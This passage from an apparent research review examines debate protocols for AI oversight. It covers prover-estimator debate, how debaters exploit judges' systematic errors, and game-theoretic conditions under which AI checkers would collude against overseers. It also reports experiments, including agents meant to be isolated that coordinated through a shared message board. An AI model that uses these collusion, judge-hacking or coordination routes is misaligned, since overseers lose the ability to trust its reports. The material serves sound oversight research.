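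A capability gap makes this harder because an expert's reasons for believing something may be very different from any argument a layperson can follow. A physicist may trust a shortcut after seeing it work on hundreds of problems. To defend the conclusion to a lay judge, the physicist has to argue through a long chain of small steps instead, and may be bad at finding errors in such a chain. Similarly, Barnes told Filan that if an AI model relies on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training data, the judge can't easily check that it did without going through the data.

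Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have realistic computing power, the judge can trust only arguments that random checking would expose if they were wrong. Such an argument must be short enough to check, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. This lowers debate's complexity class from PSPACE to *MA*, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers. Doubly-efficient debate works within this limit by making Alice write out her whole argument. For a large computer program, that would mean explaining in advance how and why every piece of the code works.

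### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the short debates without requiring Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true. The debate works like this:

1. Alice, the *prover*, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
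2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts.
4. A trusted random draw selects one of these combinations according to Bob's probabilities. A rule agreed in advance determines whether the original claim would be true in that case, and Alice's score depends on how this compares with Bob's earlier probability.
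5. Alice chooses one part, and the debate continues on that part from step 2. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question directly and this answer replaces the random draw.

Before weighting, Alice's score for a round is

a × (outcome − p),

where p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and the outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. The value of a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If he gave the claim 70% and she said "too low", she gains 0.3 if it comes out true and loses 0.7 if it comes out false. As long as Bob's estimates are consistent with each other, she breaks even on average. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer. Later rounds have higher stakes, so that if Bob lies early on,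 an honest Alice can more than recover her losses when his estimates finally meet the judge's answer.

In the prime-number example, Bob says that the number is certainly not prime and that exactly one of the four claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so every claim has a 75% chance of being true. Alice has to choose one claim and bet on whether Bob's 75% is too low or too high. If she says "too low" and the judge could settle the claim at once, she would gain 0.25 three times out of four and lose 0.75 the other time, an average of zero. Her trick relied on nobody knowing where the flaw was, but now she needs to know that herself to gain on average.

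Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with modest computing power relative to hers can keep her from gaining much by lying. If Alice can find a pattern in Bob's errors, Bob can use the same pattern to correct them. After enough corrections, Alice cannot distinguish his estimates from the truth. However, the computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of parts Alice splits a claim into. The bound includes a factor of about 4,000 for four parts and about a billion for ten, so she has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training still has to find him, because developers cannot carry out the proof's corrections without the true answers.

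An honest Alice needs to know the answer to every part, and her argument has to be *stable*. Suppose each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε. In the earlier example where 66 of 99 papers support a claim, ρ is about 4, since it takes many errors to change the majority. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100.

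Without stability, a dishonest Bob can defeat a correct argument. He claims that a flawless 100-step proof has exactly one wrong step, which is equally likely to be any of them. He therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being right, which is only one percentage point too low, but gives the conclusion no chance of being right. Alice can expose only the tiny error in whichever step she chooses. An honest Bob would give the same estimates for an obfuscated argument with one hidden flaw in 100 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues design the rules so that Alice loses in both cases. Stability is therefore necessary for getting true conclusions accepted, but not for rejecting false ones.

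This choice is sensible for safety, but it excludes many useful arguments. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, unlike many conclusions drawn from a lot of noisy evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. For a computer program, Alice could provide enough tests that Bob's doubts about any one of them would not matter much.

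The first version of the definition of stability, from 2025, contained an error that invalidated the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it for the July 2026 version, then joined Brown-Cohen in designing a different protocol for the same class of problems.

### The October 2026 protocol

That protocol comes from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Bob either objects that Alice's case is too fragile or picks a part of it to dispute. He only has to work out which combinations of errors would overturn her conclusion. He gives no probabilities and does not need to know which parts are false.

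To do this, he gives each part a weight, so that any set of errors big enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights equals ρ. In the example of the 66 papers, it takes 17 errors to change the majority, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. If Bob picks parts at random in proportion to these weights, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false. In the prime-number example, any one false claim changes the conclusion, so each of the four claims gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 4. If the rules limit ρ to 3, Alice loses as soon as she presents the split.

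The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average across many questions, so Bob might do badly on particular ones. The October protocol's guarantee holds for every question. It also doesn't require Bob to adapt to Alice's strategy. In prover-estimator debate he has to, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times in training for each update to her. However, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* contains no training experiments.

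Alice still has to find a stable way to split the claim and know the answer to each part, and everyone has to agree on how the parts combine. With ρ = 4 and ten levels of splitting, Bob may catch a lie in only about one debate in a million. Checking every part would take far more work, since splitting each claim into 99 parts at each of ten levels would produce about 10²⁰ final questions. But even the lower bound for black-box judgement is high. Being right 90% of the time on an argument this sensitive takes at least about 840,000 answers from the judge.

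### When the judge is wrong in the same way every time

All these protocols still assume the judge's final verdict is correct. A conclusion supported by 66 of 99 papers will usually survive if judges occasionally misread a paper at random. But if they always accept papers with striking results, however badly designed the studies were, they could easily get 17 of the 66 wrong, which is enough to reverse the majority.

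Repetition reduces random error. If each of nine judges has an independent 20% chance of being wrong about any claim, a majority of them will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But if the same 20% of claims mislead every judge, and the judges are right about all the others, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time however many judges there are.

Most panels fall somewhere between these extremes. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much the voting error varies. If each of K judges is wrong at rate e, and c is the average correlation between their errors, the variance is proportional to

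e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)c] / K.

With c = 0, it shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. With c = 0.5, it never falls below half the value for a single judge, and with c = 1, extra judges make no difference.

Judges' systematic errors can do much more harm than their average rate suggests, because Alice can choose where to put the flaw in a false argument. If 20% of claims mislead every judge and she has ten independent claims to choose from, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will mislead the judge. If she puts the flaw there, Bob may lose even though he disputes the right claim.

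The scoring in prover-estimator debate could teach Bob to go along with the judge's mistakes. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed only about 1/256 of the largest possible reward in the final round. Suppose a dishonest Alice can steer one debate in a hundred to a question she knows the judge will get wrong. If Bob sticks to the truth, she gains 1/100 on average, which is more than she is guaranteed when honest. Bob can prevent this by predicting the judge's mistakes too, but then both agents are learning what the judge believes instead of what is true. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes judge hacking as the default outcome of debate training with current models and protocols, unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

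*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theoretical analysis by Voudouris and colleagues (2026). Voudouris and colleagues show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and they propose juries of diverse judges as a possible remedy. The judges have to make different mistakes, because if most of them share a bias, a majority vote preserves it however large the jury is. According to Carro and colleagues, the proposal leaves open how to use the judges' confidence, whether the judges should confer before voting, and whether to mix people with AI models.

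Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater can find. For example, if nine judges are each wrong on 20% of claims, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on about 2%. If Alice has ten places to put a flaw, she then has about an 18% chance of finding one that the majority misses. With a hundred places, her chance rises to 86%. A more capable agent can probably search more places, and may also be better at predicting which ones will fool the jury.

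Developers can combine the judges' scores in a way that limits the influence of a few bad judges. *RoPoLL* proves that with ordinary pooling, a single corrupted judge can distort a jury's result by any amount, and proposes a method that tolerates corruption in up to half the jury. This method would help if a minority of judges had a bias that a debater could exploit, but not if most of them shared it.

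Other remedies restrict the debaters. Barnes suggested to Filan that developers could ban certain kinds of rhetoric, let debaters argue about whether a claim relies on a dubious persuasive trick, and stop training before the agents find the most persuasive argument possible. Barnes did not expect these measures to provide strong assurance, but thought that if people do not even slightly favour the truth when two equally matched agents argue, other methods of oversight are unlikely to work either.

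## Arguments over whether capable agents would collude

An AI agent will expose another's errors only if it gains more from exposing them than from keeping quiet. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks designers can create this incentive even for superintelligent systems, which would far surpass people at almost any intellectual task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects such systems to find ways to cooperate against their overseers that the designers did not foresee. Neither has proved his case, but game theory, complexity theory and economics help show what each side must assume.

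### Conditions that help or hinder collusion

Drexler set out his argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that has since closed. He considers superintelligent systems that only answer questions. A user who distrusts one of them could ask others to check its answers, and the usual objection is that the checkers would join in the deception. Drexler replies that collusion is fragile, and lists conditions that make it easier or harder. The version in Drexler (2025), *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, has six pairs:

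| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| There are few agents | There are many agents |
| It works even if some agents refuse to join | One refusal ruins it |
| The agents have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposing aims |
| Any agent can communicate with any other | Information passes only through a few restricted channels |
| The agents interact repeatedly and see what the others do | Each agent decides once and sees little |
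| All the agents know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler argues that developers have good reasons to choose the options in the right-hand column anyway. Several different systems will propose better answers than one, and a varied set of critics will catch more faults. Developers also tend to run a fixed model on each problem with no memory of earlier ones, which makes each answer a single decision. If any one critic can expose a deception, adding more untrusted systems can make the arrangement safer.

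He also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems, though almost isolated, infer that others like them exist and decide to cooperate. He answers that systems clever enough to infer this would also infer that systems unlike them exist, including some assigned to catch them, and would see that collusion was risky. This answer is good only if the systems are different. Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing model families did little to stop checkers from accepting the same false claims. But agents can share blind spots without sharing aims, so that finding does not settle whether they would collude.

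Debate as Irving and colleagues designed it has several of the features in the left-hand column. It uses only two agents, both copies of one model, which read and answer each other's statements. In its favour, the agents compete for a single reward, and either can foil a deception on its own.

### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Drexler posted a version of his argument on a forum for alignment researchers in 2022. Yudkowsky replied by asking readers to imagine 20 entities much smarter than themselves, all of whom would do better by cooperating than by working against one another. He thought it took some hubris to believe that you could get them to choose the worse outcome. He suggested that each might cooperate with any other that it expected to cooperate in return, or that they might use a strategy no human has thought of.

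*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) uses a political comparison to explain Yudkowsky's concern that the systems might have checks and balances among themselves and still act towards people like a government that nobody can check. In another discussion, someone pointed out to Yudkowsky that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a jargon and deal with each other more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the courts mostly work. However, a judge can usually follow what both lawyers are saying.

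Drexler did not regard the example of the 20 entities as an explicit argument. He thought that dismissing a promising approach to safety required something closer to a theorem. He claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so describing one that fails would not refute him. Paul Christiano had already asked for an explicit argument in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), where he wrote that the case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions", which he could not assess until somebody stated them. Drexler said in 2022 that he had still not seen anyone do so.

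Yudkowsky told Drexler not to expect a formal proof that superintelligences would collude, since some possible set of 20 would surely include one that betrayed the rest. He thought the harder question was what kinds of systems training would produce. He accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what anyone could do with them that would protect the world from stronger systems six months later. Drexler suggested using them to design and build defences. Yudkowsky also disliked having AIs watch one another for deception, because such AIs have to be good at thinking about minds and deception. He preferred a single AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds.

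Drexler's claim should be easier to prove than its opposite, because one working design would be enough. But an overseer has to know which design works. One forum member made this point about copies of a model, saying that they seemed reasonably likely to collude and that nobody knew how to prevent it.

Another reader doubted that large numbers make collusion harder, since dictators purge their inner circles to reduce the risk of a coup. Large numbers can make a coup easier and still make a cover-up harder, because a coup needs only enough people to join, while a cover-up needs everyone to keep quiet. Having many agents therefore helps an overseer who will act on a single honest report, but it may do harm if the agents can get what they want without unanimous support.

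A commenter on the *open agency architecture*, a proposal for building advanced AI from many separate components, found Drexler convincing about carefully designed large ensembles but agreed with Yudkowsky about unconstrained two-player games such as debate. In those games, the commenter expected the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the agents became more superintelligent.

### A repeated game between two checkers

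Suppose two AI agents check each other's work every day, and there is always a fault to find. Each agent earns 2 points a day for its own work, gains 3 for exposing a fault in the other's work, and loses 4 if the other exposes a fault in its own.

| | Other stays silent | Other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 | −2 |
| Expose | 5 | 1 |

The table gives the first checker's points. On any single day, that checker does better by exposing the other, whatever the other does. But if both expose each other, as the overseer wants, they get 1 point each, and if both keep silent they get 2 each. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

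Now suppose each checker keeps silent until the other exposes it, and from then on exposes the other every day. Let the *discount factor* δ be the value of a point tomorrow compared with a point today. Permanent silence is worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ... = 2 / (1 − δ),

while exposing the other today brings 5 points once and 1 a day afterwards, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + ... = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Silence is at least as good if 2 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which requires δ ≥ 3/4. The discount factor δ can also stand for the chance, after each day, that the two will meet again. A 75% chance means they meet on four days on average, which is enough to keep both silent. They need no messages, only a shared expectation about what each will do.

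In this game the threshold is the bounty divided by the penalty. If the overseer raises the penalty from 4 to 10, each checker has more to fear from the other's retaliation, so the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.3 and collusion becomes easier. If the overseer instead keeps the penalty at 4 and raises the bounty to 4, the threshold rises to 1, and the checkers do no better by both staying silent than by both exposing faults. If the bounty exceeds the penalty, the checkers could plant faults for each other to find and share the profit. The safest setting is therefore a bounty equal to the penalty, so that one checker gains exactly what the other loses, as in debate.

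The overseer can also make betrayal harder to notice. If a checker has probability q of finding out that the other has exposed it, the two stay silent only if δ is at least 3 / (3 + q). This threshold is 6/7, or seven days on average, when q is one half, and 30/31, or 31 days, when q is one tenth. This supports Drexler's condition about agents that see little of what the others do.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the repeated-game result. If all the players prefer some outcome to an equilibrium of the single game, they can sustain that outcome when the game is likely enough to continue. The same theorem covers binding contracts and a mediator that acts for players who delegate to it. The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because permanent betrayal is also an equilibrium.

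They also tested six language-model agents, each with instructions to maximise its own points, in four social dilemmas. On a scale from 0 (everyone betrays the others) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the average result was:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with records of past behaviour | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Same partner, 80% chance of another round | 0.59 |
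| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues want agents to cooperate, so an overseer who wants rivalry can apply their results in reverse by changing the agents' partners often and giving them no way to pay or bind one another. In a simulation where better-scoring models became more common over 1,000 steps, the result with a repeated partner rose to 0.99. Selecting agents for performance could therefore make them better at colluding in repeated games. However, these were small games with explicit payoffs, which are much easier to reason about than a software audit.

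### What single decisions change

If each checker acts only once and remembers nothing, neither can retaliate, so exposing the other is always the better choice. Sound theory therefore supports Drexler's preference for fixed models without memory. The recent models in *CoopEval* also nearly always betrayed each other in games played only once.

Christiano shows how other routes to collusion might remain. In his example, each of two agents can steal a cookie every day for 1 point, but if the other interferes, the thief loses 2 points and the other gains 1. Despite these incentives, both could still steal if each commits to interfering only if the other does. If they cannot make commitments, they can retaliate in later rounds. If they meet only once, they might read each other's reasoning, or use anything they can observe about each other to communicate. If they cannot communicate, they might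 still cooperate by knowing how the other thinks or by simulating the other.

Christiano makes the case for worrying but is not yet convinced by it. Developers mostly train models by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a model in whatever direction would have improved its score on the latest example. Under certain mathematical conditions, the trained model's total score over many rounds will be nearly as good as any fixed alternative would have achieved in the situations that actually arose. An agent that lets a thief escape does worse in this comparison than one that interferes. The comparison holds the thief's behaviour fixed, so the agent gets no credit for any favour the thief might do it later.

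The theorem applies to a simpler kind of optimisation problem than training a neural network. Christiano also acknowledges that training might produce an agent that does its own planning and would collude, even though the training process would not. He limits his reassurance to agents whose developers optimise each action for its immediate result. He largely agrees with Yudkowsky about agents with long-term goals of their own, and thinks a designer should expect them to pursue some combination of those goals. Current agents that plan long tasks may be more like these agents than most systems of 2015 were.

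### Collusion between copies

Two copies of a model may not need repeated interaction, messages or commitments to collude. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Under *causal decision theory*, the agent should consider only what its choice will cause. Its choice cannot affect the copy, so it should betray. Under *evidential decision theory*, the agent should also treat its choice as evidence of what the copy will do. If it stays silent, the copy almost certainly will too, so it should stay silent.

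Philosophers have argued about this for decades, but it is becoming a practical matter for AI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents might come to act alike, either by sharing an origin, such as a base model, or by separately arriving at similar solutions to the same task. The paper proves that idealised agents which predict their own actions along with the rest of the world will take such similarities into account, and that this can lead them to cooperate where ordinary game theory rules it out.

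Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, extend the idea to agents that are only partly alike. Let b be the probability an agent gives to the other switching strategy in the same way if it switches. For the two checkers, silence is stable if

2 ≥ b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5,

which gives b ≥ 3/4. This is the same threshold as for the discount factor. In the repeated game, a checker that breaks the silence expects the other to expose it from the next day. Here it expects that the other is probably exposing it already. Single decisions remove the first reason for silence and leave the second.

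Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their partner, from 0% to 100%, and had them play a single prisoner's dilemma. Six went from always betraying at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. The other three did not follow this pattern:

- GPT 5.4 mini betrayed its partner at every level.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%.
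- The older GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

The percentages are rough because each decision was sampled only ten times. Most of the models seem to have cooperated out of self-interest, since their reasoning hardly ever mentioned the welfare of both players.

Hiding the similarity score may not prevent this. Some models cooperated when they learned only that a score existed, and two responded even to random scores. Models that judged similarity by reading each other's reasoning consistently rated themselves as very similar. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents which plan optimally reach stable cooperation in simple dilemmas by inferring whether others behave as they do. Kundu and colleagues, however, found that cooperation became very difficult with more than two players, which supports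 Drexler's condition on numbers and the middle view of debate.

The scoring rule in debate still offers some protection, because even exact copies gain no points from silence if the bounty equals the penalty. But the rule covers only rewards the overseer controls. Suppose the bounty and penalty are both 4, and each agent also values the success of the deception at v, perhaps because both want the overseer to approve a certain program. Two unlike agents that meet once will stay silent only if v is at least 4. If they have a 75% chance of meeting again, v has to be at least 1. For exact copies reasoning evidentially, any v above zero is enough. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for copies that share even a weak preference about the world, and weakest for unlike agents that care only about their score.

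Drexler advises counting several copies as a single source of information and giving roles such as proposer and critic to different systems. He adds that some restrictions work even on copies. Without communication, they cannot coordinate on anything new that only one of them has learned, and without a shared clock, they cannot time their actions together. An overseer can also rewind copies, as Guan and colleagues do with a single agent. Christiano hopes that developers can influence which decision theory an agent uses. Current trends may make this harder, since Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably.

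### What isolation can achieve

Complexity theory gives the clearest support for restricting communication. Under Shamir's theorem, written IP = PSPACE, a judge who questions one untrusted agent, or *prover*, can verify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that with two provers who cannot communicate during questioning, the judge can do so for exactly the problems in *NEXP*, those whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Most computer scientists believe that NEXP is much larger than PSPACE, in which case this result, known as MIP = NEXP, means that adding the second prover would let the judge verify answers to many more problems.

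A map-colouring example shows why the second prover helps. Alice and Carol both claim that a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The judge picks a border at random and asks Alice for the colours of the countries on either side. Alice can always name two different colours, so her answer alone proves little. The judge therefore asks Carol, who is in another room, for the colour of one of those two countries.

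Carol does not know which border Alice was given, so her possible answers amount to one fixed colouring of the whole map. If three colours are not enough, that colouring must have at least one border with the same colour on both sides. When the judge picks that border, Alice has to contradict Carol about at least one of the two countries, and there is at least a 50% chance that the judge asked Carol about a country on which they disagree. On a map with 1,000 borders, the judge catches the lie at least once in 2,000 rounds on average, and has a better than 99% chance of catching it within 10,000 rounds.

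A map could be so large that this would take exponentially many rounds. The theorem's proof avoids this by encoding the solution so that any error affects a large share of the possible answers. It relies on polynomial equations, as Shamir's proof does, so it does not extend easily to questions of human judgement.

Alice and Carol may both want to deceive the judge, and may agree on their whole strategy beforehand. The judge does not need them to be rivals as long as they are isolated while they answer. If they can talk, Alice can tell Carol which border she has, and they can give matching answers. Two provers who communicate freely are no more useful than one, so the judge can again verify only problems in PSPACE.

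Real agents may find channels that their designers did not intend. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to use a shared message board in July 2026. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This is strong evidence that large numbers and intended isolation do not by themselves prevent coordination, but weaker evidence about debate, because nobody had set these agents to compete against each other.

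*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026) argues that collusion among agents should surprise nobody, since developers train them to work together on large coding tasks and colluding takes the same skills. A reader objected that collusion means a secret agreement, which developers could train agents to avoid. But METR found that the agents it studied rarely tried to hide from people, so training them to avoid secrecy might not have stopped them.

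### One honest party

*Refereed delegation* relies on at least one agent being honest, rather than on keeping the agents isolated. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed a practical version in 2011 for a client who pays several cloud providers to run the same long computation. If two providers give different results, the client repeatedly halves the range of steps to find the first one where they diverge, as in the debates about long calculations, and checks that step. The providers send short digital fingerprints of their intermediate states, so the client never has to read a whole state.

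The client gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest, even if all the others are working together. With ten providers, the client accepts a lie only if all ten agree on it, because a single different answer would give the client a disagreement to investigate. Drexler's case is strongest in this setting, since collusion fails unless every provider takes part.

Adding agents makes it more likely that at least one is honest only if their choices can differ. If each of ten providers independently has a 50% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one is honest is 99.9%, but it stays at 50% if they are copies that always make the same choice. The honest provider must also be able to do the computation, so a weaker trusted model cannot fill this role on a task that only the untrusted models can perform.

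### Paying a supervisor to report

An overseer may have to rely on one AI system to supervise another, and economists have studied the human equivalent. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole modelled an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The principal sees how much the agent produces, but cannot tell whether this reflects hard work or an easy task. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the task was easy. The agent would then want to bribe the supervisor to hide this proof, so that the agent can keep earning good money for little effort.

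Tirole assumes that the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it, and that the supervisor and agent can make side deals they will keep. Under these assumptions, the principal can do as well as possible with a contract that gives the supervisor and agent no reason to collude. The contract must reward the supervisor at least as much for reporting as the agent would offer for silence.

Suppose hiding the evidence is worth 10 to the agent, and a fifth of any bribe is lost in keeping it secret. The supervisor can then receive at most 8 from the agent, so the principal has to pay the supervisor 8 to report the evidence. If the supervisor finds such evidence 30% of the time, preventing collusion costs the principal 2.4 on average. Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont later argued that the principal can also lower the value of hiding the evidence by tying the agent's pay less closely to performance.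 However, this gives the agent less reason to work hard.

Developers overseeing AI agents face the same bidding problem with less information. They can set the reward for a report, but they may not know what a supervising model values or what the other agent could offer it. The assumption about forgery also becomes less safe as the capability gap grows. A supervisor that can fabricate convincing evidence might collect the reward by accusing honest agents, or threaten to accuse them unless they cooperate. Raising the reward would then encourage false reports as well as true ones.

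## Experiments in which people and weaker models judge debates

Even when two agents really compete, the judge has to pick the right winner. Researchers test whether judges can do this by staging debates on questions with known answers and counting how often the judge is right. The debaters are people or fixed models that follow instructions. They have no incentive to collude and, unlike agents in training, do not learn from the verdicts.

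### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success. Two debaters read a short science-fiction story, and a judge who had not read it chose between two answers to a hard question about it. One debater defended the right answer and the other the wrong one. Both could show the judge short quotations, which the software certified as genuine. Judges lost points for each extra round, so they could not just wait for the debaters to reveal the whole story. On average they saw only 3.5% of it.

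Most of the participants belonged to New York University's debate team. With these skilled debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference. When arguing alone for the wrong answer, GPT-4 fooled judges 13% of the time, while human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. An opponent adds little when judges can detect the deception without help.

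Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models generate 16 arguments at a time and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were then right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. The judge's accuracy rose with the persuasiveness of debaters but fell with that of consultants.

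In 46% of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in a third of them the judge had stopped too early. Stronger debaters and more patient judges should make both problems rarer, which is also encouraging for debate. In consultancy, the most common problem was that a dishonest consultant withheld the decisive passage, and a more capable agent would presumably be better at that.

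However, these results depend on the certified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### Information gaps and skill gaps

The judges in these experiments lacked information but not skill. Once a debater showed them the decisive sentence, they could understand it as well as the debater could. In Goldman's terms, a certified quotation turns an esoteric claim into an exoteric one. By contrast, the overseer of a very capable programming agent may have the whole program on the screen and still not see what is wrong with it.

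*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of gap across nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models of varying strength judged. When only the debaters could read an article, debate worked better than having the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article worked better still.

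The results were mixed on subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did better without debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

A little algebra shows why an information gap flatters debate. Suppose a judge would be right with probability a when answering alone. Debate corrects a share f of the judge's wrong answers and spoils a share h of the right ones. The judge's accuracy after the debate is

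a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f,

which is an improvement only if f/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A judge who has not seen the text is right about half the time, so debate helps as long as it corrects a larger share of answers than it spoils. A judge who is already right 85% of the time needs f to be almost six times as large as h. A skill gap also tends to make f smaller, because the judge may not follow the argument that would correct the mistake.

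Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but they acknowledge that consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also tested open consultancy, where the agent chooses its answer, and a matching form of debate. With a lone consultant, judges were about equally likely to be convinced whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, they were much better at noticing a wrong answer but somewhat worse at accepting a right one. On the tasks without a hidden article, these effects roughly cancelled out. Debate is still preferable there if approving bad work does more harm than rejecting good work, as it does when the verdicts serve as a training signal.

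### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps a judge who can see all the information. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a puzzle about the rule behind a set of grids. A second copy of the model, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model, the judge, read the exchange and labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

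They scored the judges with *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it uses a label with the share of cases deserving that label that it identifies. Macro-F1 penalises a judge that approves everything. If 70% of solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate | Judge checked the reasoning (consultancy, debate) |
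|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

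The last two results are not significantly different from zero, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers used simpler instructions. The last column gives the share of a reviewed set of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself instead of summarising what the agents had said.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking after the critic spoke. The judge then scored within three points of the critic. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic.

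This qualifies the old hope that checking a solution is easier than producing one. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at finding them, but two of them still gave their judges no help. The critic had to be better at checking than the judge, and its objections also have to be simple enough for the judge to test. As the capability gap grows, the first condition should become easier to meet, but the second may become harder. An input that makes a program fail is an ideal objection because the judge can work through it. Objections to a research plan may not be as easy to test, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to such work.

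Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals changed almost no verdicts, so a single independent critique may be enough for judging finished work. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant still helped judges less than debate did, which suggests that the critic's disagreement matters more than the extra material. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions also failed in the same pairings, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only one of them holds.

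### Checking the wrong claims

Checking helps only if the judge checks something that matters. Another experiment from 2026 tested this with 106 questions about three invented worlds. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a page-long description of a world and debated each question three times. The judge could not read the description but could ask another model whether the description supported particular statements. The table gives the share of debates won by the dishonest side.

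| Checks allowed | Judge as capable as the debaters | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

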